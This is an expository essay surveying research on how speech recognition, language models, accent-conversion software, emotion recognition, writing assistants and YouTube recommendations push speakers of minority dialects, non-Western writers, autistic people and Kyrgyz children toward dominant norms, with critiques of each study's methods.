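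Other recent tests show how much results depend on the system and the conditions. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares error rates by ethnicity and accent, and *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) tests models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| System and condition | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | White speakers, 2.8% | Black speakers, 8.5% | *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* |
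| Whisper large-v3 | White speakers, 9.4% | Black speakers, 10.2% | *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* |
| Whisper large-v3 | Canadian accent, 3.6% | Indian accent, 19.0% | *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no noise | US accent, 6.7% | Indian accent, 7.2% | *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with noise | US accent, 27.3% | Indian accent, 43.1% | *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* |

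Whisper has a smaller gap in error rates between Black and white speakers than Qwen, but Qwen makes fewer errors for both groups. A buyer who compared only the gaps would choose the system that is worse for everyone. The absolute error rate probably matters more than the gap in pressuring people to adapt, because people change their speech when a device fails them, not when it works even better for their neighbour. Gemini nearly closes the gap in a quiet room, but people also use their phones in noisy places such as kitchens and buses.

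Speech recognition is even less accurate for Arabic speakers. In *Almieyar* (2026), a test on several Arabic dialects, the best system had an average error rate of 34.9%. Many of the errors were only a letter or two off, and the dialects have no fixed spelling, so the score may overstate how bad the transcripts are.

### What people do about the errors

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their use of voice technology. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to get better results, and 20 were bothered by having to. One participant, aged 18 to 20, objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

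The researchers, some of whom worked at Google, chose people who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke, so the 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for African Americans in general. Even these participants were divided on whether they had to adapt because the technology does not understand people of their race. Fifteen agreed and eight strongly disagreed.

The study also does not establish what the participants changed, and whether this is pressure to assimilate depends largely on that. Earlier research on Siri found that people lengthen their vowels after an error, which has nothing to do with dialect. Anyone might do that for a listener who is hard of hearing. Leaving out the grammar one grew up with would be closer to assimilation.

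Liang and Wassink asked about this in more detail at their three sites other than Atlanta. About 71% of respondents there slowed down, 73% spoke louder, and 60% changed their words. Across all four sites, 26.5% imitated the way the voice assistant talks. Imitation is the closest of these to assimilation, because assistants in the United States have mostly had standard American voices. Someone on the Gulf Coast compared the effort to "talking to a foreigner", which makes the machine the outsider. Others blamed themselves. One person in Tucson knew the machine was at fault but still always asked what they were doing wrong.

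*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (2022) studied older Black adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information, where a failure matters more than it does when asking for a song. Code-switching means moving between languages or dialects to suit the listener. People who already do this with doctors and employers find it easier to adapt to a machine, but the machine also adds another situation in which they have to do it.

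### When the transcript is right and the judgement is not

When the recogniser gets every word right, including "she happy", the transcript preserves the speaker's dialect. Many products now pass the transcript to a language model, which may answer a question, summarise a call or rank an applicant. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect alone changes what such models conclude about a person.

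The researchers adapted the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers, to test the model without mentioning race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English version that meant the same. They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Only the dialect could explain a difference in the probabilities. They also used unmatched tweets in the two dialects, because people differ in what they say as well as how they say it.

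Across 12 models, the words most strongly tied to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These words were closer to what white American students said about Black people in 1930s surveys than to anything recorded since. The models also linked speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. Given only a tweet by a person on trial, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a convicted murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

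These figures do not predict real sentences, because courts do not decide cases from tweets. But they isolate a cue that a model could use when a recruiter asks it to read applicants' social media posts. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and misspelled text, and neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors accounted for the results.

Larger models handled the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Preference training made GPT-3.5 choose much more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 when asked directly about African Americans, raising the average rating from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For people identified only by their dialect, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because it is widely recognised, but that few people check how a model treats a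 dialect.

The newest model they tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, but later work has not shown that the problem has gone away. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) repeated the test with finer ratings and found more bias when the model compared the two versions of a tweet directly than when it rated each alone. This matters for hiring because recruiters mostly compare candidates. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the automated raters used in preference training do about 4% worse on African American text, so this stage of training may steer models toward white mainstream English. The problem also extends beyond the United States. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found that models linked dialect speakers with less education, and that explicitly stating that someone spoke a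 dialect made the bias worse.

Speakers can protect themselves by writing and talking in the standard variety whenever software might be analysing their words. But unlike someone whose smart speaker has just played the wrong song, they can't tell that anything went wrong, so only those who have heard about the bias feel pressure to adapt, while the rest are still harmed by it.

### Accent conversion in call centres

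Call-centre workers in India and the Philippines often train to lose their accents and take American names for work, according to the UCLA Initiative to Study Hate. Software can now do part of this job. Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* explains that it shifts an agent's pronunciation toward standard North American or British English during the call while keeping the person's underlying voice. Companies do not publish their exact methods. In research systems, one neural network typically identifies the speaker's sounds, and another produces the same sentence with different pronunciation but the original pitch and tone, within a fraction of a second.

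The best-known supplier is Sanas, a start-up in Palo Alto. Teleperformance, a French company with 490,000 employees, invested $13 million in it in 2025, TechSpot reported. Teleperformance's deputy chief executive said that customers sometimes struggle to understand Indian agents and that the software "creates more intimacy", as quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*. Sanas says that its clients have shortened the average call by 8–12%, raised sales by 17% and increased customer satisfaction by as much as 20%, according to CX Today's *Teleperformance Uses AI to Neutralize Indian Call Center Agent Accents*. These are the vendor's own figures, and they all measure benefits to the employer. Sanas also says that the software protects agents from racist abuse. This is plausible, and would be easy to test by counting abusive calls with the software on and off.

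Critics on a KQED radio programme argued that accent-softening software hides prejudice without addressing it. The Conversation's *Why AI software softening accents is problematic* reports the wider complaint that it erases people's identity, along with the puzzled response of Sanas's co-founder, Sharath Keshava Narayana: "Why isn't it a beautiful thing?" The OECD's *AI Accent Masking in Canadian Call Centres Sparks Transparency and Labor Concerns* (2026) reports that Telus Digital uses Tomato.ai's software on the voices of agents abroad. Unions object that this misleads customers about where their calls go and could cost Canadians work. Telus says it wants to support communication, not erase accents. Vonage, another supplier, says it deliberately leaves its conversion slightly robotic so that callers do not think they are talking to someone local. It has planned versions for Filipino and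 Latin American accents.

Accent-conversion software lets a call-centre agent in Manila talk as she likes, so strictly speaking it doesn't make her assimilate. That may be much better than months of accent training, and some agents may be glad of it, although the suppliers' figures don't cover agents' opinions. But the software builds in a norm more openly than any other product in this section, because its purpose is to move people toward that norm. Agents whose employers require it can avoid it only by leaving the job. Callers also hear fewer Indian accents, so they get less practice at understanding them, which makes calls harder for agents who don't have the software.

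Much of the benefit would remain if the caller controlled the conversion. Someone who has trouble following an agent could switch it on, like subtitles, and would know that it was running. An agent in Bangalore who cannot follow a caller from Glasgow could do the same. This would treat a difference in accents as something both people have to bridge rather than as the worker's defect. Software designed this way would probably sell less well, because the companies that pay for it are the ones answering the calls.

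### Faces, attention and the European ban

A speech transcript can be checked by listening to the recording again, but judgements about feelings usually have no right answer to check against. Developers of emotion recognition typically collect pictures or videos of faces, ask raters to label them as angry, happy and so on, and train a network to reproduce the labels. The product therefore estimates how those raters would label a face.

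Facial expressions are a poor guide to what a person feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl in anger less than a third of the time, and often scowl when they are not angry. Emotion recognition software also misreads some groups more than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue tested two commercial products on photographs of 400 professional basketball players, and one scored Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling just as much. A review by Trevisan and colleagues (2018) found that autistic people show facial expressions less often and for less time than other people. Software trained on neurotypical raters' labels will probably misread autistic people more, though researchers have tested this much less than they have tested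 how software handles dialects.

Software sold as a way to measure attention has a similar flaw. It usually relies on where the eyes point, and some autistic people listen better when they look away. In 2018 a school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds to judge their expressions and behaviour. One pupil told reporters that they no longer dared to be distracted. Most children can look attentive by sitting up and facing the board, but an autistic child may have to mask all day to do so.

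Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The lawmakers gave two reasons. The first is that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies, so the systems are unreliable and may discriminate. The second is that workers and pupils have much less power than the institutions monitoring them, so they cannot easily refuse. These reasons are close to the second and fourth conditions for pressure to assimilate, which are the burden on people who differ and the difficulty of leaving.

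The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. It does not cover software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of emails. It also does not cover software that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers, because fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not track its agents' anger by voice but may track its customers'. The workplace ban also applies to job applicants, and its safety exception does not allow general monitoring of stress. Outside work and education, for example in shops or at borders, emotion recognition remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires measures such as testing and human oversight.

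The lawmakers' first reason does little to justify treating work differently from other settings, since a face is no easier to read at a border than in an office. Their second reason, unequal power, justifies it better, but an asylum seeker has even less power to refuse than an employee. The medical exception is also a concern. The guidelines give helping autistic employees or students as an example of a permitted use, which could mean a tool an autistic person chooses to make sense of a tense meeting, or one that trains them to look less autistic.

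### Would better data remove the pressure?

The obvious remedy is to train on recordings of more people, which works up to a point. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used software to find African American English in a large collection of recordings and trained a recogniser further on what it found. Errors on the dialect fell by 7.7% and the disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms, so about three fifths of the disparity remained.

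More general data seems to help less. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors caused by dropping "is" or shortening "test" to "tes" did not consistently shrink. The effects of the two features were additive, so engineers can work on them one at a time. Dialects also change. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) notes that African American English varies by region and generation, so a recogniser that handles it well today will need updating.

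Lower error rates should reduce the pressure on people to adjust their voices, but nobody seems to have checked whether those who have learned to do so stop once speech recognition improves. Accuracy also doesn't capture every harm. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* distinguishes three. Misrecognition is a wrong transcript or no support for the language at all. Misalignment is a transcript with the right words but the wrong meaning, as when software reads a Twi expression of admiration literally and turns it into an insult. Mistrust remains after people give up on a product, and it reinforces itself because the company gets fewer corrections from people who have stopped talking to its device.

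The framework sets out a five-step audit. The auditors define the setting and the risk, and build test material from the way people there really talk. They appoint fluent local evaluators alongside a technical one, and label each failure by type. Then the local evaluators settle disagreements and decide what needs repair. This would catch errors that a word count misses, such as a wrong tone in Yoruba, which can turn one word into another. But nobody has yet tried the audit in full, and small communities may struggle to find enough evaluators. The paper also overstates its starting case by putting the error rate for standard American English at 5%, when the study it cites found 19% for white speakers.

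Its most interesting suggestion is that communities should sometimes be able to choose not to be recognised. Better recognition makes people easier to monitor. In 2021 the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that several American states used Verus, software that relies on Amazon's speech technology, to transcribe prisoners' phone calls and search them for keywords. Black Americans are heavily over-represented in those prisons. A recogniser that transcribed their speech accurately would spare some of them false suspicion over a misheard word, but it would also let the authorities monitor everyone's calls more thoroughly. Bennett and Keyes's argument that fairness does not justify a bad tool is fairly strong here.

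The remedy also creates a risk. To find more African American English for training, the 2023 study needed software that could detect it from sound alone. A company could use the same classifier to sort callers by race. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* found that systems that identify people by voice picked out the right white speaker 78% of the time on average, and the right Black speaker 66%. Closing that gap would protect Black bank customers from being locked out of their accounts, but it would also make it easier to trace Black protesters from recordings.

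So the decision to improve a speech recogniser should depend on error rates and also on who will use it on whom, how long they keep the recordings, and whether the speakers can refuse. A community that controls its own system, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does, can answer those questions for itself. Most speakers of a dialect have no such body to decide for them, and they want different things. Refusing improvements on behalf of all African American speakers might hinder the police, but it would also fail those who want a phone that understands them.

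## Pulling what people write and see toward the dominant culture

Unlike a speech recogniser, which makes it hard for people to keep talking as they do, a writing assistant makes it easy to write like somebody else. People can ignore its suggestions without getting an error message, and the words it offers are often good. It is much less forceful than an eye-contact trainer, so it is harder to tell whether it pushes people to change or just helps them.

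### The likeliest next word

Many email programs, browsers and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences using a language model. The model gives each possible next fragment a probability, based on the text it learned from, and the program shows a likely one. Suppose that of every 100 people in that text who named a favourite food, eight named pizza, five named sushi and one named biryani. A program that shows only the most likely answer will suggest pizza to everyone, although 92 of the 100 preferred something else. Most systems add some randomness, and preference training changes the odds, but common answers keep an advantage.

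A simple sum shows how far a suggestion can move someone's writing. Put style on a scale, such as the number of polite phrases per 100 words. Call the writer's own score *o*, the score of the suggested text *d*, and the share of the final text that comes from the suggestion *r*. The final text then scores (1 − r)o + rd, which means it has moved by

r(d − o).

If a writer would normally use six polite phrases, the suggestion uses two, and half the final text comes from the suggestion, the writer ends up using four. The shift is large when the suggestion is far from the writer's own style or when the writer keeps a lot of it. People keep suggestions partly because pressing a key is quicker than typing, so *r* can be high even when they would have preferred their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) lists earlier findings that suggestions lead people to use more predictable language, shorter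 sentences and more stock phrases.

### Writing about Diwali with a tool that suggests Christmas

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country all their lives. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow a model of culture by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which runs from visible things like food to values that people hardly notice they hold.

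The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with AI suggestions. Whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept with the tab key or ignore by typing on. The researchers did not tell the model to be American, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

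| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Time per text, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program could tell the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often it could tell from the leave emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
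| Indian writers who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

The similarity figures come from software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Texts from the two countries grew more alike, and so did texts within each country. To find which way each group's writing moved, the researchers compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who did not. Indians with suggestions moved toward the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans with suggestions moved toward the Indians' by 0.12, both of which are small effects.

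The leave emails are the more striking result, because they don't mention things like biryani or Bollywood stars that would reveal the writer's background. With suggestions, a program could tell the two groups apart only 60% of the time, when always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions had nearly erased the difference. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since a grammar checker found that errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Part of the change was in vocabulary. Without suggestions, the Indian writers used a narrower range of words than the Americans. With suggestions, that gap disappeared, which many teachers would call an improvement.

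Other changes look more like a loss. One Indian participant who wrote without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets and a time of happiness and warmth. Participants without suggestions mentioned regional ways of cooking biryani and what to eat with it, while those with suggestions tended to call it rich and flavourful. Once someone had typed enough to show that the subject was Diwali, the model's suggestions were about the right festival but described it as a visitor might.

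Indian writers relied on the suggestions more, with 53% of their text coming from the model against 42% for the Americans. They saved about 99 seconds per text and the Americans about 71, a difference that could be chance. So the Indian writers got at least as much help overall, but had to accept more of somebody else's wording to get it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, but this holds only for the speed gained per accepted suggestion.

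The experiment gives weaker evidence that the suggestions changed what people like. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none of the 24 without did, while the share choosing Christmas barely changed. The similarity tests count thousands of pairs of texts from the same 118 people as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants wrote for a few minutes for $2, and the study did not follow up on their later writing. Agarwal and colleagues call the result "concrete evidence of AI colonialism", which is too strong for a study of assisted wording. But it is good evidence that a default can pull one group's writing toward another's while saving both groups time.

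### The pull works in both directions

India is a former British colony and English is a second language for most Indians, so the result might depend on that history. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) compared 86 Japanese and 89 American employees who wrote in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to an imaginary supervisor, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, a button displayed a complete draft, one direct and the other full of apology and deference. The researchers counted indirect and deferential expressions per 100 words.

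Without help, the Japanese employees used more of these expressions than the Americans. The direct draft lowered the Japanese employees' count by 3.70, and the deferential draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90. A draft in the style of the writer's own country changed the count by only 0.23 for the Japanese and 0.53 for the Americans.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but much of this is arithmetic. Words from the draft made up between 87% and 95% of the average final email, so *r* was close to 1 and the shift had to be about as large as the distance between the draft and the writer. It is more surprising that people kept so much, even in a message to a superior. They probably kept more because no real boss would read the email. The researchers had also picked drafts with the greatest contrast, and they left out anyone who did not open both. That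 removed more than a third of the Americans, several of whom said they wanted to write from their own feelings or did not trust AI with delicate matters.

The pull can therefore occur without a colonial history, and an American can drift toward Japanese manners as easily as a Japanese person can drift toward American ones. History and market power affect whose manners are the default. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japanese, all three produced more deferential drafts than in English. A Japanese employee who writes in Japanese may get a partly suitable draft. An Indian who writes to an Indian boss in English will probably get a draft that follows American manners, because the model can't infer the Indian setting from the language.

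### Do people's texts grow more alike, and stay that way?

Homogenisation is the narrowing of differences between what people from different groups write, see or value. Researchers often measure it with cosine similarity, which can mislead. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines Liu's earlier finding that conservative users of a Reddit forum began to sound more alike after late 2022. The kind of software Liu had used scores longer texts as more similar regardless of topic. Cutting the same comments to different lengths changed their similarity by up to eight times the reported effect. Conservative users' comments had been getting shorter and then stopped, and length alone reproduced 81% of the difference Liu had found between conservatives and liberals.

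This casts doubt on some claims that the internet has grown more uniform since ChatGPT, but much less doubt on experiments like the ones above. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and saw little risk in those that compare groups at the same point in time using software built to compare meanings. They also re-analysed a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which people who had seen one AI-generated idea wrote short stories that were more alike than those by people who had seen none. The effect held with three measuring tools, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations.

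Not every experiment finds that AI makes people's writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half the sessions allowed AI. About 70% of the students in those sessions used it, and a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-generated. But their essays were no more alike than those from sessions without AI. Similarity changed by 0.003 from a base of 0.788. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, there was still no difference in similarity. The students who had been allowed AI also did better on a test that week.

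Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essay questions leave room for many good answers. How the students used ChatGPT may also matter, since far more of them asked it to explain a concept (56%) than to draft text (29%), which keeps *r* low. They also attended the same college and had the same introductory reading, so there was less variety to lose.

An earlier experiment points the other way. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a household object, every day for a week. Half of them had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Their ideas were better than the other students' on those days, but no better once they lost access. Their ideas also became more similar to one another, and this lasted. A month later, when the students listed uses for a sponge without help, the ChatGPT group's ideas scored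 0.39 for similarity, against 0.33 for the other group's. The two groups' scores had been almost identical before the experiment.

The students in China practised for five days on tasks where ChatGPT supplied the ideas, while the American students used it once, mostly to learn. That could explain the difference, but so could chance, since the first study had only 61 people. Neither study compared people from different cultures. The experiments also do not show whether Indian writers would keep an American style after months of suggestions, which is the most important question for assimilation.

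How people use the tool seems to change the outcome. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions and found that AI improved quality and made the essays more uniform in some respects, but more varied in the range of perspectives they covered. With more specific instructions, the same model increased variation in the depth of argument instead of reducing it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people's answers followed an AI suggestion in wording, structure and sentiment, most strongly when they received a complete answer rather than an outline. In a follow-up, a live display of how closely the text matched the suggestion helped writers decide how much of it to keep.

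Scientific writing shows what heavier use of language models might do. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of authors' native languages in English research abstracts. These traces have weakened since language models arrived, and they weakened much further when a model rewrote the abstracts. The larger drop is an upper limit on the effect in practice, because few researchers have a model rewrite everything. Losing these traces also benefits authors whose reviewers look down on foreign-sounding English.

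### Relief and "automated masking"

Autistic people who use chatbots describe both benefits and losses. For *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. Another language model filtered out unrelated posts, two researchers checked a sample of its decisions, and 3,984 posts remained. The lead author then coded them, setting aside those about other people's experiences, and grouped the results into themes.

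Many users wrote about the relief ChatGPT gave them. One typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and the reply helped. Others gave it a jumble of tasks and asked what order to do them in. Some liked that, as one put it, "I don't have to mask with an AI". Users also pasted in confusing messages to find out what the sender meant, and had ChatGPT soften their own. One wanted to tell a colleague that they had asked three times and got nothing but vague promises. ChatGPT's version was a calm paragraph asking the colleague to take the lead.

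Some people came to rely heavily on this translation. One user eventually ran every email through ChatGPT, felt that algorithms were "interacting with people through me", and called it "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues call this automated masking, in which the software hides a person's autistic traits and the person's own voice is lost. In the sum above, *r* has risen to nearly 1. Masking without software is exhausting, so automating it may spare people much of the strain. But coworkers get used to a tone that the person can't produce alone, and each success can persuade the person that their own way of writing isn't good enough.

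The study can't show how common either experience is, because people who post about ChatGPT are likely to have strong feelings about it, and Ma and colleagues report themes, not proportions of users. The posts do show that the same feature can relieve someone and later trap them.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tests whether chatbots themselves encourage masking. Gupta and Buryi wrote 24 prompts, some of which asked how to force oneself to be more "normal". They ran these on a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four invented user profiles, including an autistic user and one with ADHD. They tested each prompt with no background, with the profile alone, and with the profile plus explicit instructions, one of which forbade advice to imitate neurotypical people. Two other AI models scored each of the 576 answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly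 it encouraged masking.

With no background, the average score was 0.56 for Claude and 0.78 for GPT, so the answers did not encourage masking much. The profile alone hardly changed these scores (0.58 and 0.76), although the answers contained far fewer words like "maybe" and about one emoji each. With the explicit instructions, the scores fell to 0.31 and 0.50, drops of 44% and 36%. A user who only mentions being autistic may therefore get much the same advice in a different tone.

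Gupta and Buryi also wanted to measure stereotyping and infantilising, but their two AI judges disagreed too much for those scores to be usable. They also count any encouragement to mask as harm, even when someone asks for it because they have a job interview.

### When the system notices the difference

One remedy for a single default is to let the system adapt to the user. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, examined what happens when it does. They took 12 documented stereotypes about autistic people, among them that they are introverted, unemotional, dangerous, obsessive, uninterested in romance and unusually honest. For each, they wrote an everyday dilemma with two options. In one, the user's coworkers are going for drinks, and the user is tired and unsure whether to join them. In another, friends have arranged a date, and the user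 is anxious about going. In a third, a stranger bumps into the user in the street and doesn't apologise.

Six models then wrote variations, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. The researchers first checked that each scenario tested its stereotype by having the user claim the trait ("I have poor social skills") or its opposite and seeing whether the advice changed. Then they compared the advice given when the user mentioned being autistic with the advice given when they didn't. They collected 345,000 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.

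When a user disclosed autism, most of the models gave advice influenced by stereotypes of autistic people as introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. They more often recommended skipping social events, avoiding confrontation, staying with the familiar and not pursuing relationships, which could prolong a user's loneliness.

A change in advice isn't always harmful. Some autistic people find a noisy bar more draining than their coworkers do, and permission to go home may be what they need. Of the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, some found the cautious advice affirming, while others called it infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from meeting their social needs. The audit forced a choice between two options, whereas a real chatbot can ask a question first. Companies have since released newer models, so the size of the effect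 today is unknown.

Black users of writing tools have met both failures. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Many liked how the tools made their writing look more professional. But the software did not recognise names and expressions common in Black communities, and some participants found its corrections hurtful and feared they would further marginalise their culture. The feeling that the software "wasn't built for us" is close to what users in Atlanta and Tucson said about voice assistants. Participants were also uncomfortable when ChatGPT tried to write African American English, because it seemed to be making assumptions about them, and they wondered where those assumptions came from.

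The study's thirteen participants, found largely through the lead researcher's own networks, can't represent Black Americans in general, and someone else might enjoy a chatbot that writes the way their family talks. But developers still face a dilemma, because a system that treats everyone alike pulls them toward the majority, while one that adapts to a group pulls its members toward an average or a caricature of that group. Adapting to a group therefore replaces one wrong *d* in the sum with another, since neither describes the person who is typing.

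Adapting suggestions to each writer is a better option. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers took about 28–30% of their final drafts from AI suggestions. When the suggestions matched their own style, writers used about five percentage points more and felt more strongly that the text was theirs. Using more of a suggestion does little to a person's style if the suggestion already resembles it. Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask users for samples of their writing. This would not work for everybody, though. An autistic employee may have masked in old work emails, and a system that learned from them would reproduce the masking. A person can also outgrow their old style, and some people would rather not give a company their writing.

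### Cartoons in Kyrgyzstan

Software also affects which languages people see and hear. In Kyrgyzstan, a Soviet republic until 1991, Russian was once compulsory at school and necessary for a good career. Governments and activists have since promoted Kyrgyz, but parents told researchers that YouTube was teaching their children Russian. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested this fear in *Empire Amplifier*.

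The researchers used sock puppets, which are simulated users that follow a script, to search YouTube and browse its recommendations as a child might. Some experiments used equal numbers of popular search terms in Russian and Kyrgyz. In others, the simulated child first watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons to signal a clear preference for Kyrgyz. They ran the tests in Bishkek, the capital, where people speak both languages, and in Kochkor, a village where Russian is rare. Research assistants at a university in Bishkek identified the languages in 10,741 different videos.

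YouTube's search results favoured Russian over Kyrgyz, especially for subjects that interest children. The child who had watched Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new user with no history. The results were similar in both places, so the local language made no visible difference. UNICEF, a state television channel and popular international cartoon makers all publish Kyrgyz material that YouTube could have recommended.

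Escher and colleagues could not see how the system works, so the cause is uncertain. There are probably far more children's videos in Russian than in Kyrgyz, with far larger audiences, and a system that promotes whatever keeps people watching would favour them even if no one at the company had thought about Kyrgyzstan. The audit also did not follow real children. The evidence that the videos affect how children speak comes from earlier fieldwork in Bishkek and from parents who hear their children repeat what they watch.

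Still, this case fits the argument about colonising better than the writing tools do, because it has a documented history of imperial rule and the language that benefits is the one that rule imposed. It also nearly meets all four conditions for pressure to assimilate. Russian has long been the language of advancement, families who want Kyrgyz have to work against the recommendations, and they had no say in how the system works. They can do something about the fourth condition. The researchers found that some household habits significantly reduced the Russian share, such as sharing a device between generations instead of giving each child a phone. A poor family may share one phone anyway, and a busy one may have bought a second to keep the children quiet.

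YouTube belongs to an American company but promotes Russian-language content, so it is strengthening another country's empire. A country's colonial past also doesn't always predict what a system will promote. When the team ran the same audit in Algeria, a former French colony, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran, not videos in French. The team declined to interpret this result without knowing what Algerians themselves worry about.

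### Help or pressure

These tools also have real benefits. The Indian writers finished their texts a third faster, and some of the Black participants felt they came across as more professional. Autistic users completed messages they might otherwise never have sent. Standard English can also protect people from the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models against speakers of African American English. A job applicant who lets software rewrite a cover letter may be making a shrewd decision, and Táíwò would object to calling this a sign of a colonised mind.

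The defence is stronger for each person than for the group. Once most applicants polish their letters, an employer may start to read an unpolished one as careless, and the next applicant has less choice about using the tool. Nobody in the experiments above faced that penalty. Participants in India lost only time by ignoring the suggestions, and writers across both countries accepted only 12% of those they saw. Judged by the four conditions, a writing assistant in a laboratory has a dominant norm and gives its users no say, but they can easily refuse it. Refusing is harder in an office where the boss expects the assistant's tone.

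People can also learn to reject some of AI's suggestions, as bilingual students have shown. *Writing back with AI* (Alhabbash, Al Mohammedi and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages, based on interviews with nine Arab students in the United Arab Emirates who used AI for academic writing in English. The students first trusted the tool's authority, then noticed cultural and linguistic mismatches and became uneasy with its standard phrasing. They went on to negotiate how much of their own voice to keep, adapt the tool strategically, and argue for more inclusive AI. They also became more aware of their own language. They were university volunteers with the time and education to question a suggestion, and someone writing to a landlord in a third language may have less of both. Still, their progress is evidence against the idea that people simply absorb whatever AI suggests.

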